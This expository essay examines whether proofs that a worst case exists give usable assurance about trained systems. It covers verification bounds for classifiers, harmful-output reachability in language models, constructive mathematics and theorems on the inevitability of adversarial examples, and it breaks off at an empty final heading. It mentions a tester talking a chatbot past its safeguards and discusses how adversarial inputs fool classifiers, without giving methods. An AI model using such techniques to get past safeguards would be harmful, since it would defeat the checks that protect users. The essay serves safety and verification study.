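# Whether proofs that a worst case exists give usable assurance about trained systems

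## What it means to say that a worst case exists

A worst case of a trained system is an input on which the system behaves at least as badly as on any other input under consideration. For many trained systems, a short proof guarantees that a worst case exists, although nobody could run the system on every input to look for it. People deciding whether to rely on the system usually also want to know how bad the worst case is and whether it exceeds a threshold that matters to them. The open question is how much the guarantee helps them decide.

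A trained system is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure has adjusted on example data. Once training stops and the weights stay fixed, the program is a function in the mathematical sense, with one output for each input. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a neural network this way, as a function from lists of n real numbers to lists of m real numbers. The book's smallest example takes one number x and returns max(0, 2x + 1). An image classifier is the same kind of object on a larger scale: pixel intensities go in, one score per class comes out, and the program reports the class with the highest score. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can answer the same prompt differently each time. There the fixed function runs from a prompt to the probabilities of the possible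 answers.)

### A classifier and its worst-case value

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits correctly reads an image of an 8. A small change in the pixels, from a smudge or deliberate tampering, could make it read a different digit.

The input set X is the set of inputs that a claim about the system covers. Here it contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most some small amount ε. The harm score h assigns a number to the system's behaviour on each input, with higher numbers being worse. A natural choice is the highest score that any wrong digit receives minus the score for 8, so that h is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. The worst-case value M is the least upper bound of h over X, which is the smallest number that no harm score on X exceeds. It is a maximum when some input in X reaches it. A witness is an input at which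 h reaches a stated value. For example, a smudged 8 with h = 0.3 is a witness for 0.3. The threshold τ is the highest harm score that an acceptable system may reach, which is 0 here.

Researchers who verify networks use similar definitions. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) defines the worst-case margin for each wrong class as the maximum, over all allowed changes to the image, of that class's score minus the true class's score. It counts the image as robust when every margin is below 0. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) combines the classes into a single function, much as h does, and requires that function's upper bound to be at most 0.

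M depends on X as much as on the system. A textbook chapter, *Extreme and intermediate value theorems*, illustrates this with the function x² + 1, whose maximum is 5 on the interval from −1 to 2 and 101 on the interval from −10 to 10. For image classifiers, most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, as Albarghouthi points out, and noise has no correct label from which to compute h. Claims about these classifiers therefore tend to concern the neighbourhoods of real images rather than every possible image.

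### The extreme value theorem

The extreme value theorem guarantees that M is a maximum. If X is a non-empty compact set and h is a continuous real-valued function on X, then X contains an input x* such that h(x*) ≥ h(x) for every x in X. For inputs made of finitely many real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. A bounded set fits inside some box, and a closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Continuity means that when inputs approach a limit in X, their scores approach the score of that limit. *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* gives the theorem for compact sets of real numbers, and the same argument works for any number of pixels.

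The proof first shows that h has an upper bound on X, then that h reaches its least upper bound. Suppose h had no upper bound. Then we could pick inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, …, where the nth has a score of at least n. Because X is bounded, some subsequence converges by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, and because X is closed, its limit lies in X. By continuity, the scores along the subsequence must approach the limit's score, which is finite. But they also grow without bound, which is a contradiction. So h has an upper bound, and therefore a least upper bound, M. Now we pick inputs whose scores approach M and take a convergent subsequence again. Its limit x* lies in X, and continuity gives h(x*) = M, but the proof includes no method for choosing the subsequence.

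The digit classifier meets the hypotheses. X is closed because "at most ε" includes the edge of the neighbourhood, and it is bounded because pixel intensities have a limited range. Ruan and colleagues show that networks built from the common kinds of layer are Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. This property is stronger than continuity. A cruder harm score, 1 for a misread image and 0 otherwise, is not continuous, but it still has a maximum because it takes only two values.

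The conclusion can fail if any one of the hypotheses is dropped. Let h(x) = x on [0,1), the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. This set is bounded but not closed. Here M = 1, and no input reaches it, since for any x the point halfway between x and 1 scores higher. On the whole real line, which is closed but not bounded, the same function has no upper bound. For a failure of continuity, let h(x) = x for x below 1 and h(1) = 0, on the closed interval [0,1]. The scores approach 1 as x approaches 1, but no input scores 1, so there is no maximum. *The Min/Max Theorem and Bolzano’s Intermediate Value Theorem*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, uses a variant that equals x strictly between 0 and 1 and equals 1/2 at both ends, and so has neither a maximum nor a minimum.

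The hypotheses are sufficient but not necessary. One of Albarghouthi's specification exercises uses the function x + 1 for all x ≤ 0.1. This set of inputs has no lower bound, so it is not compact, but the function still has a maximum of 1.1, at x = 0.1.

The difference between a least upper bound and a maximum matters less for a safety decision than the counterexamples suggest. If M is greater than τ, then τ is not an upper bound, so some input in X scores above τ whether or not any input reaches M. For example, if h(x) = x on [0,1) and τ = 0.99, no input reaches M = 1, but the input 0.995 scores above τ. Whether an input reaches M can affect the decision only if scores must be strictly below τ, rather than at most τ, and M equals τ exactly.

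### Finite input sets

The theorem is unnecessary for digital inputs. A digital image stores each intensity as a whole number within a fixed range, so there are only finitely many images of a given size. Any finite, non-empty list of scores has a largest member, which can be found by going through the list and keeping the highest score so far. A maximum therefore exists even if the function is not continuous.

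That procedure is infeasible even for small images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour channels per pixel, hence 3,072 numbers, and with 8 bits per channel each number has 256 possible values. That makes 256^3072 images, or about 10^7398. A machine that had tested 10^18 images a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36 of them. Restricting X to small changes to a single photograph still leaves too many images to test. If every channel value may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, the photograph can have 17^3072 neighbours, about 10^3780. Text has too many possible inputs as well. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are 10^5000 prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long.

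So a maximum certainly exists, and exhaustive testing will never find it.

### Four claims about a worst case

Someone who talks about a system's worst case may be making any of four claims:

1. M exists.
2. M is at least L, where L is some number.
3. M is at most U, where U is some number.
4. Scores above τ are rare when inputs follow a stated probability distribution.

A toy example shows why evidence for one of these claims should not be taken as evidence for another. Let X be the interval [0,1], let the threshold τ be 0.5, and let h(x) be the larger of 0.2 and 0.9 − 10,000 × |x − 0.7|. The graph is flat at 0.2 except for a narrow spike that reaches 0.9 at x = 0.7. Because h is continuous and X is compact, a maximum M exists, and one can know this without seeing the formula. Testing x = 0.70001 gives a score of 0.8, which establishes that M is at least 0.8 and therefore over the threshold.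 One can prove from the formula, without testing any input, that M is at most 0.9, because 0.9 minus a non-negative number never exceeds 0.9. Although the system fails in its worst case, if inputs arrive uniformly at random it fails on average only 8 times in 100,000, because the score exceeds 0.5 only when x is within 0.00004 of 0.7.

Most people who use the phrase "existence proof" informally mean a witness. For example, a tester might talk a chatbot past its safeguards and call the transcript an existence proof that the safeguards can fail. The transcript does prove existence, and it proves more than the extreme value theorem does, because it comes with an input and a score. An existence theorem in mathematics need not identify the object. People also use the phrase informally to mean that something is feasible, as when they call one network that researchers have managed to verify an "existence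 proof" that verification can be done. That example is evidence about the method, but it does not verify any other network.

An upper bound requires a proof that covers every input in X, usually by using a simplified problem whose maximum a computer can calculate. The bound may be correct but too loose to help. Maleki and Adibi give bounds for one image whose true class is 8. A loose version of an earlier method by other researchers produced negative bounds for eight of the nine wrong digits, but its bound for the digit 2 was 0.0355, which leaves open whether some allowed change makes the classifier label the 8 as a 2. A tighter version, applied to the same image and network, gave −0.1793 for the digit 2 and lower values for all the others. So M is at most −0.1793 and no allowed change can fool the classifier, although the looser bound was not enough to prove it.

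Together, a witness and a proof give the bracket L ≤ M ≤ U. If L is above τ, the system fails on X, and if U is at or below τ, it passes. If L ≤ τ < U, the question stays open until somebody finds a worse input or a tighter proof. Ruan and colleagues designed an algorithm that raises L and lowers U until the gap falls below a chosen tolerance, provided that a suitable Lipschitz constant is available.

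Brackets for single images can be combined into a bracket for a whole test set. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Maleki and Adibi certified 36% of the images as robust and found that at most 48% could be, which left 12% undecided. A ceiling like this comes from counting the images on which attacks succeed. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports brackets on the robust error, the share of images that some allowed change makes the network misclassify. For networks that had undergone one form of robust training, an exact solver finished in time and the lower and upper bounds were equal. For ordinarily trained networks it ran out of time, and for some of them the gap between the bounds was especially large. The width of the bracket thus depends partly on how the network was trained, and a wide bracket does not show that the true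 error is near the upper bound.

Papers bound different related quantities, so the same result can be a lower bound on one and an upper bound on another. For example, a successful attack raises the lower bound on robust error and reduces the upper bound on robust accuracy. *PROVEN* (2018) gives a "certified lower bound" on the smallest distortion that can change a classification. In the terms used above, this is an upper bound on M, because it proves that h stays at or below 0 throughout the neighbourhood of that radius. The paper then considers a probabilistic setting, in which the perturbations follow a given distribution. A claim that something is rare requires such a distribution, but M is defined without one. A sample can be used to estimate how often scores exceed τ, but its highest score is only another lower bound L on M.

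### Usable assurance

In systems engineering, an assurance case is a set of claims about a system, supported by argument and evidence. IEC (2019) describes this idea, which is central to the previous edition of the field's international vocabulary. ISO (2025) publishes the current edition. A claim about a worst case gives usable assurance if it specifies a threshold and the confidence it deserves, covers the inputs the system will receive in use, and applies to the system as deployed.

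Albarghouthi describes a claim from work by Katz and colleagues on a neural network that steers an aircraft away from others. The network scores each possible manoeuvre and takes the one with the lowest score. When the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own is fast, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. This claim gives a threshold and defines X precisely, but specialists in collision avoidance would have to judge whether these conditions, and others like them, cover what happens in flight, and even they may miss corner cases. Albarghouthi, like some other verification researchers, thinks that choosing the right property is harder than proving it.

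The claim must concern the deployed system, so a proof about an earlier set of weights is not enough. A proof about exact real numbers also needs an argument that rounding in the actual hardware does not invalidate it. A correct proof rules out a worse input inside X, so any remaining doubt is about its assumptions and the software that checked it. A statistical claim should come with a confidence level, such as 95%.

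The statement that M exists includes no threshold, and it would be true even of a classifier that read every 8 as a 2. A witness above τ can satisfy all four conditions, but only for the opposite conclusion, that the system is unacceptable, and only if the input could occur in use.

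## What bare existence does and does not establish

Suppose an evaluator learns only that a classifier's harm score reaches a maximum on X. Probability theory determines how much this should change the evaluator's confidence that the classifier is safe.

### The likelihood-ratio argument

Call a system safe if M ≤ τ and unsafe if M > τ. The argument that existence is no evidence of safety has three premises:

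1. The extreme value theorem holds equally of safe and unsafe systems, because its hypotheses concern X and the continuity of h and do not mention τ.
2. An evaluator who knows that the hypotheses hold should therefore expect a maximum with probability 1 if the system is safe, and also with probability 1 if it is unsafe.
3. By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

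The likelihood ratio here is 1/1 = 1, so the odds stay where they were. For a prior probability of safety of 0.9, the calculation is

P(safe | a maximum exists) = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9.

By comparison, if every safe system and half of the unsafe ones pass a test suite, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of safety from 0.9 to about 0.947. A safe system has no witness above τ, so finding one lowers the probability of safety to 0.

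Mandelkern (2024), in *Constructive Mathematics*, gives an everyday example of a true but useless statement. You ask a friend whether to take an umbrella to lunch, and the friend answers that either it will rain or it will not. The answer is true whatever the weather, so it doesn't help you decide.

The second premise assumes that the evaluator already knew the theorem's hypotheses held. If not, learning that they hold can be evidence about safety. For example, if 80% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones rejected inputs outside a fixed range, perhaps because careful developers add such checks more often, learning that a system has this check would raise the probability that it is safe from 0.9 to about 0.923. But the evidence comes from the check, and once the evaluator knows about it, the theorem adds nothing further.

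### Why every harmful text is possible

With language models, people might mistake a fact about the architecture for a discovery about a particular model. A language model assigns a score to each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −10 become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.000005. Powers of e are always positive, so in exact arithmetic such a model never gives a token a probability of zero.

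The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Softmax makes each of these probabilities positive. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a softmax model therefore gives every token string a nonzero probability, including strings that can never appear in training data because they split words in ways the tokenizer never does.

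Every such model can therefore produce any harmful text that fits within the allowed length, in response to any prompt. Suppose a harmful text has 200 tokens, and each token has a probability of one in a million. The whole text then has a probability of 10^−1200, and nobody will ever see the model write it. Another model may write the same text one time in ten. Both models can produce a harmful output, so knowing that such an output is possible doesn't help to tell them apart (the likelihood ratio is 1).

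The total probability of harmful outputs can distinguish them. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, observe that this probability is rarely exactly zero for a fixed prompt, and try to bound it. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines a similar quantity, "harmful reachability", on the premise that a model may refuse a request while assigning non-negligible probability to harmful continuations. Estimating such small probabilities is a separate problem.

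### How truncated sampling breaks the premise

Many deployed systems do not sample from the full softmax distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, as *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines it, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level, and gives every other token a probability of exactly 0. With token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and a level of 0.9, it keeps only the first two tokens, and their probabilities rise to 2/3 and 1/3. The system then cannot generate any text that has either of the other two tokens at that step.

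Changing the temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution but, unlike truncation, leaves every probability positive, as *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper also measures how often truncation rules out tokens that human writers chose. On average across five open models and three kinds of text, top-k sampling excluded about 18% of these tokens with k = 10 and about 8% with k = 50. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 also excluded about 8%.

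A text is unreachable if even one of its tokens is excluded. If each token of a 100-token text had an independent 8% chance of exclusion, the text would be reachable about once in 4,200 cases. But exclusions can depend on one another, and Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that token-level rates do not determine how many passages remain reachable. They measured ordinary prose, and harmful texts may have different rates.

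Under truncation, "a harmful output is possible" can be true of one system and false of another. Proving the claim requires showing a harmful text whose every token survives truncation, and disproving it requires ruling out all such texts. Truncation alone does not make a system safe, because it removes improbable tokens whether or not they are harmful. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning its probability in the language that the model imitates. People write harmful texts, so this guarantee does not exclude them.

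The effect of a restriction also depends on what it rules out. Vieira and colleagues propose ways to give zero probability to every token string that the tokenizer would not produce. This removes a huge number of token strings, but each piece of text keeps its standard encoding, so no harmful text becomes impossible.

### Existence as a target for training

A defender of existence theorems can accept all of this and reply that the theorem was meant as a step in other arguments, not as evidence of safety. For example, it shows that M is a definite number, which both certification and worst-case training require. Certification puts an upper bound on M, and worst-case training adjusts the weights to lower M instead of the average harm.

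Let h(w, x) be the harm score of input x at weights w, and let M(w) be the worst-case score over all inputs in X. By Claude Berge's maximum theorem, proved in 1959, M(w) is continuous in w if X is non-empty, compact and independent of w, and h is jointly continuous in w and x. The full theorem also allows X to vary with w in a suitably continuous way.

To prove the version with a fixed X, let weights w₁, w₂, … approach w.

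- M(wₙ) cannot stay below M(w) by a fixed amount. Some input x* reaches M(w). Its scores h(wₙ, x*) approach M(w), and M(wₙ) is at least as large as each of them.
- M(wₙ) cannot stay above M(w) by a fixed amount either. Suppose that M(wₙ) ≥ M(w) + δ for infinitely many n and some positive δ. For each such n, choose an input xₙ that reaches M(wₙ). Because X is compact, a subsequence of these inputs converges to some x′ in X. By continuity, h(w, x′) is at least M(w) + δ, which is impossible because no input scores above M(w) at weights w.

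A small change in the weights can make the worst input jump. Let X be [0,1] and h(w, x) = w(2x − 1), where w is a single weight. Then M(w) is |w|, which is continuous, but the worst input is 0 when w is negative and 1 when w is positive. A tester who saved the worst input before an update cannot assume it is still the worst afterwards.

Assurance requires a numerical bound on how much M can change when w changes, and the theorem does not provide one. If h(w, x) = 1,000,000 × w × x for non-negative w, M is continuous, yet raising w by one millionth raises M by 1. An evaluator therefore cannot infer from continuity alone whether a particular round of further training has moved M past τ. Continuity also does not make M easy to calculate. In practice, worst-case training usually searches for a high-scoring input and lowers the score there, so it works with a lower bound on M.

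### The margin below a threshold

If X is compact, h is continuous and every input scores strictly below τ, then the maximum M is also strictly below τ, because some input x* attains it and h(x*) < τ. This looks directly useful, since every input then scores below τ by at least the positive margin τ − M.

If no input attains the supremum of the scores, every input can score below the threshold τ without there being a positive margin. For example, if h(x) = x on [0,1) and τ = 1, every input scores below τ, but the margin is zero because scores get arbitrarily close to 1.

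If the margin is positive and the hardware's error on every score is smaller than the margin, rounding cannot raise any score to τ. Together with Berge's theorem, a positive margin also implies that a sufficiently small change to the weights keeps every score below τ.

The theorem assumes that every input scores below τ, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out. Evaluators usually establish this by proving an upper bound U below τ, which already gives a known margin of τ − U. The theorem adds something only when a proof shows that each input scores below τ without giving a single bound below τ for all inputs. Even then, it guarantees only that the margin is positive. A system that scores τ − 10^−12 on every input satisfies the assumption, but its margin could be smaller than an ordinary rounding error.

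### Testing ever denser points

Because the maximum M exists, exhaustive testing also has a number to converge to. Suppose a tester tries larger and larger finite sets of inputs, so that the distance from any point of X to the nearest tested input shrinks towards zero. Then the sampled maximum converges to M.

For the proof, choose any tolerance δ > 0 and an input x* that reaches M. By continuity there is a distance r such that every input in X within r of x* scores above M − δ. Once the tested inputs are dense enough, at least one of them lies within r of x*, so the sampled maximum is between M − δ and M. (An input that merely scores close to M would do in place of x*. The same convergence therefore occurs on [0,1), where h(x) = x has no maximum, and the result owes more to continuity than to attainment.)

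The proof gives no way to find r without knowing more about h, so a tester cannot tell when the test points are dense enough. The spike from the previous section shows the problem. There h(x) was the larger of 0.2 and 0.9 − 10,000 × |x − 0.7|, and τ was 0.5. Suppose the tester divides [0,1] into equal steps and halves the step length each time.

| Step length | Inputs tested | Sampled maximum |
|---|---|---|
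| 1/2 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 1/64 | 65 | 0.20 |
| 1/2,048 | 2,049 | 0.20 |
| 1/4,096 | 4,097 | 0.41 |
| 1/8,192 | 8,193 | 0.41 |
| 1/16,384 | 16,385 | 0.78 |

The system appears to pass every round down to a step of 1/2,048, even with more than 8,000 tests. A narrower spike would stay hidden for longer, and for any number of tests there is a continuous function whose spike they all miss. A known Lipschitz constant would rule out spikes that are too narrow and so give a rate of convergence.

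### The dispute over pure existence theorems

Mathematicians were already arguing about the value of existence proofs in the late nineteenth century. Leopold Kronecker insisted that such a proof should construct the object explicitly from whole numbers. David Hilbert disagreed, and his work on invariants became a test case.

An invariant is a polynomial in the coefficients of an algebraic expression that keeps its value under certain changes of variable. The discriminant b² − 4ac of ax² + bxy + cy² is an example. Hilbert proved in 1888 that a finite list of invariants is always enough to build all the others, but his proof did not produce the list. Paul Gordan, who had worked on the problem for twenty years, objected, "This is not mathematics, it is theology".

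*David Hilbert and His Mathematical Work*, a 1944 obituary by the mathematician Hermann Weyl, reports that Hilbert went on defending existence proofs but later also found an explicit limit on the weight, a measure of complexity, of the invariants needed as a starting point. That limit made it possible to calculate them and met Gordan's demand. The earlier existence proof had shown that a finite list existed, but calculation required the explicit limit.

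L. E. J. Brouwer renewed the criticism of pure existence proofs in the early twentieth century, even though, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* notes, his own fixed-point theorem was non-constructive. He objected to proving that an object exists by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that it does not. Hilbert replied that forbidding such reasoning was like taking away an astronomer's telescope. He thought existence proofs had a merit of their own, because they leave out the details of individual constructions and bring many cases under one idea.

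Constructive mathematicians read "there exists" as "we can construct", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*. Errett Bishop, who rebuilt much of analysis on this basis in 1967, held that anyone who proves that a number exists should show how to find it. Mandelkern, who defends Bishop's programme, considers ordinary existence theorems incomplete rather than useless. They can save people from searching for counterexamples that cannot exist, and they often point to a constructive theorem with a slightly weaker conclusion or stronger hypotheses. But someone who needs the object itself also needs a way to find it, which a bare existence proof does not provide.

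The extreme value theorem is one of the disputed results. According to the *extreme value theorem* entry on nLab, an online mathematics wiki, the theorem fails in general for functions on an interval in constructive mathematics, although approximate versions still hold. If a function comes with an explicit rule for how close two inputs must be for their scores to differ by at most δ, a constructive mathematician can calculate M to any accuracy and find inputs that score nearly that high. This is more useful to an evaluator than the classical theorem, because the rule provides the rate that dense testing lacked.

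Schools of constructive mathematics disagree even about the margin result. nLab reports that, for functions on [0,1], it is equivalent to the fan theorem, a principle about infinite branching trees that Brouwer accepted. The margin result is false in the Russian school, which admits only numbers that a program can compute, because a function can stay below τ at every computable point and still have τ as its least upper bound.

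The constructivist demand is still too weak for assurance because it sets no limit on how long a search may take. Constructivists accept existence claims about finite collections because a finite search can settle them. A digital image classifier has finitely many inputs, so its worst case exists by their standard as well as by Hilbert's, even though the search would outlast the universe. Mandelkern recognises the practical difficulty when he remarks that calculating a needlessly exact route to the oasis would waste time. An evaluator needs a method that finishes before the decision is due, but neither side made that a condition of existence.

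### Systems without a worst case

The existence claim can be false for some systems. An agent, a system that takes a series of actions and responds to their results, may have no limit on the length of an interaction. X then contains interactions of every finite length. If h is the total money lost and the agent can lose a dollar at every step, the scores have no upper bound, so M is not finite and some interaction exceeds any given threshold.

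A bounded harm score may not have a maximum either. Suppose an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step, and let the harm score h be the probability of at least one such error in n steps, so h = 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 0.63 after 1,000 steps and 0.99995 after 10,000. Its least upper bound is 1, which no finite interaction reaches. If the threshold τ is 1, every interaction scores below it, but with no margin, because longer interactions score arbitrarily close to 1.

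Berge's conclusion fails here as well. M is 0 if the chance of an error per step is exactly zero, and 1 if the chance is positive, however small. Reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion would leave M unchanged, although the agent would be far safer over any realistic period. M is therefore the wrong measure for such an agent unless the claim also fixes a length.

In the generation procedure that Nazeri and colleagues describe, the model has a limited context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The oldest token drops out whenever a new one arrives, so there are only finitely many possible contexts. One of them is the worst for the next token, but the harm from successive steps can still accumulate without limit.

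One remedy is to give later harm less weight. If each step can do at most one unit of harm and counts for 99% as much as the step before, the total never exceeds 100, but a disaster at step 1,000 counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of the same disaster at the start. The other remedy is to cap the length. Vieira and colleagues define language models over token strings of every finite length, whereas Nazeri and colleagues stop after a fixed number of tokens, which makes the set of possible outputs finite. Similarly, if an agent's interactions are capped and each step has finitely many possible inputs and actions, a maximum is guaranteed to exist. The claim covers only interactions within the cap, so the deployed system has to enforce it. If the agent can save notes and resume in a new session, the step count has to carry over too.

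## Theorems that prove failures must exist

The extreme value theorem doesn't locate the worst input or give its score. Some other existence theorems are more informative. They use a system's average error rate to prove that errors lie within a stated distance of most inputs. Researchers developed most of these theorems to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong because someone has deliberately changed them slightly.

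### From an error rate to nearby errors

Suppose that an input is a list of n numbers, each following the standard normal distribution independently of the others, and that a classifier gets a fraction μ of such inputs wrong. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is at most t, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. Then the fraction of inputs within straight-line distance r of an error is at least

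Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r).

In the easiest case, a classifier errs exactly when the input's first number is at most some value a. Its errors fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. They have probability μ = Φ(a), so a = Φ⁻¹(μ). An input is within r of this half-space exactly when its first number is at most a + r, which has probability Φ(a + r) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r). The formula therefore holds with equality.

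The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in 1974 and Borell in 1975, covers error sets of every other shape. Among shapes of equal area in the plane, a disc gains the least area when we add a border of fixed width. Similarly, among sets with probability μ under the Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when we add all inputs within distance r. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the inequality in this form.

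For μ = 0.001, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −3.09. Setting r = 3.09 gives Φ(0) = 0.5, so at least half of all inputs lie within 3.09 of an error. Setting r = 6.18 gives Φ(3.09) = 0.999, so at least 99.9% lie within 6.18 of one. These distances are small compared with the inputs. The squared length of an input averages n, so an input of 3,072 numbers, such as a small colour image, has a typical length of about 55. The two distances are about 6% and 11% of that length. The figure of 3.09 does not depend on n. With only three numbers per input, a typical length would be about 1.7, so an error 3.09 away would not be close.

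The inequality links worst-case behaviour to an average, μ, which a tester can estimate by classifying random inputs, without searching for bad ones. Let X be all the inputs within 3.09 of an input x, and let the harm score be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For at least half of the possible choices of x, the worst-case value M is 1, so X contains an error. The inequality does not identify those choices or the direction from x in which the error lies.

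### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) bounded the distance to the nearest error in an artificial task. The classifier had to tell which of two spheres a random point was on, where the spheres shared a centre and had radii of 1 and 1.3. Among sets of equal area on a sphere, a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off, has the smallest neighbourhood. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate on that sphere, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions with an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.10.

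A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million fresh ones. An attack that moved points along the sphere still found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Across 60 further networks of three designs, errors were about as far away as the theorem allows for the observed error rates, so better training could have moved them much further only by also making them rarer.

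The theorem applies only if the error rate is above zero, however, and a network could reach zero on this task. One of the designs has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, so Gilmer and colleagues could tell from its weights whether it made any errors. After training on 50 million points, it made none. After training on one million, it passed a test of 20 million points, but errors still existed because most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. When they started training from a perfect solution, errors appeared even as the average loss fell.

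### Bounds that hold for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for an error rate. They considered images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Their bound says how often a random image from that class is either misclassified or within distance ε of an image that the classifier puts in another class. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give it, the probability is at least

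1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest value of the class's probability density. If the class is uniform noise, U is 1. With ε = 1, which in an image of 3,072 numbers means a typical change of 0.018 per number, the bound is then 99.3%.

This bound applies even to a perfect classifier, because an adversarial example here is any nearby image labeled as a class other than the original's. If the changed image really belongs to that other class, the new label is correct. To infer a failure, an evaluator therefore also has to argue that small changes preserve the true class, which is plausible for photographs but not for uniform noise.

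The bound is also very sensitive to U. If 8 of the 3,072 numbers stay in the lower half of their range and the rest remain uniform noise, U is 2⁸ = 256 and the bound at ε = 1 falls below zero. Real images are far more restricted than this. A bound below zero does not prove that failures exist, but it does not show that the classifier is robust either.

Fawzi and colleagues assumed that a smooth generator produces the data, without assuming that the pixels themselves are spread out. A generator is a function that turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into an image, and it is smooth if moving the numbers by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for more than 80% of images some change of size at most 2L alters the classifier's label. They also proved a version for real images that the generator only approximates,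 in which the bound on the average distance to a label change grows by the approximation error.

Fawzi and colleagues calculated their bound for a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. It implied that, for any classifier, a change of at most 10% of the typical image length would alter the label of at least a quarter of the generated images. For the three networks they tested, changes of 0.02% to 0.2% were enough, which is 50 to 500 times smaller than the bound. Some of this gap may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness, as they acknowledge. But the theorem does not explain most of the measured weakness, and better training might remove much of it.

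### Whether real data fit the assumptions

The main objection is that natural images are not spread out like a Gaussian or a sphere. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) developed this objection into two theorems in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Conversely, a robust classifier does exist if every class is concentrated on its own region and the regions are far enough apart.

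Pal and colleagues give an example in which one class is concentrated near a single point on a sphere and the other is spread over the rest. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous, and a simple flat boundary classifies the data robustly. Pal and colleagues argue that natural images are probably concentrated too, since human vision copes well with small changes and researchers have certified classifiers on standard image sets. This answers the claim of inevitability, but their positive theorem is also an existence theorem and, as they point out, gives no general method for constructing the robust classifier.

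Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar problem with their own result. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they constructed a set of inputs that contains about 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. Therefore, no theorem that uses only the error rate can prove that errors on MNIST must be much closer than that. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Its errors were that close because of how it had learned the task, not because the geometry of the data required it.

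Robustness also depends on more than the number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging the MNIST digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged once distances are scaled to match. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Networks were much easier to fool on the photographs, whether or not they had been trained on adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

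More recent work makes the geometric explanation look less complete. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced the same photographs to a range of resolutions and found that each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space as resolution rose. Most of the inevitability theorems assume the opposite. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution, and the paper leaves open whether the data or the networks' design is responsible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

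Other researchers have tried to replace the assumption with a measurement or a different assumption. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates the concentration of a data distribution, which limits how robust any model can be on that distribution. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the geometric argument to image networks with random weights. A proof about random weights does not automatically apply to trained weights, although the paper cites earlier existence proofs for trained two-layer networks.

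### Noise around a real image

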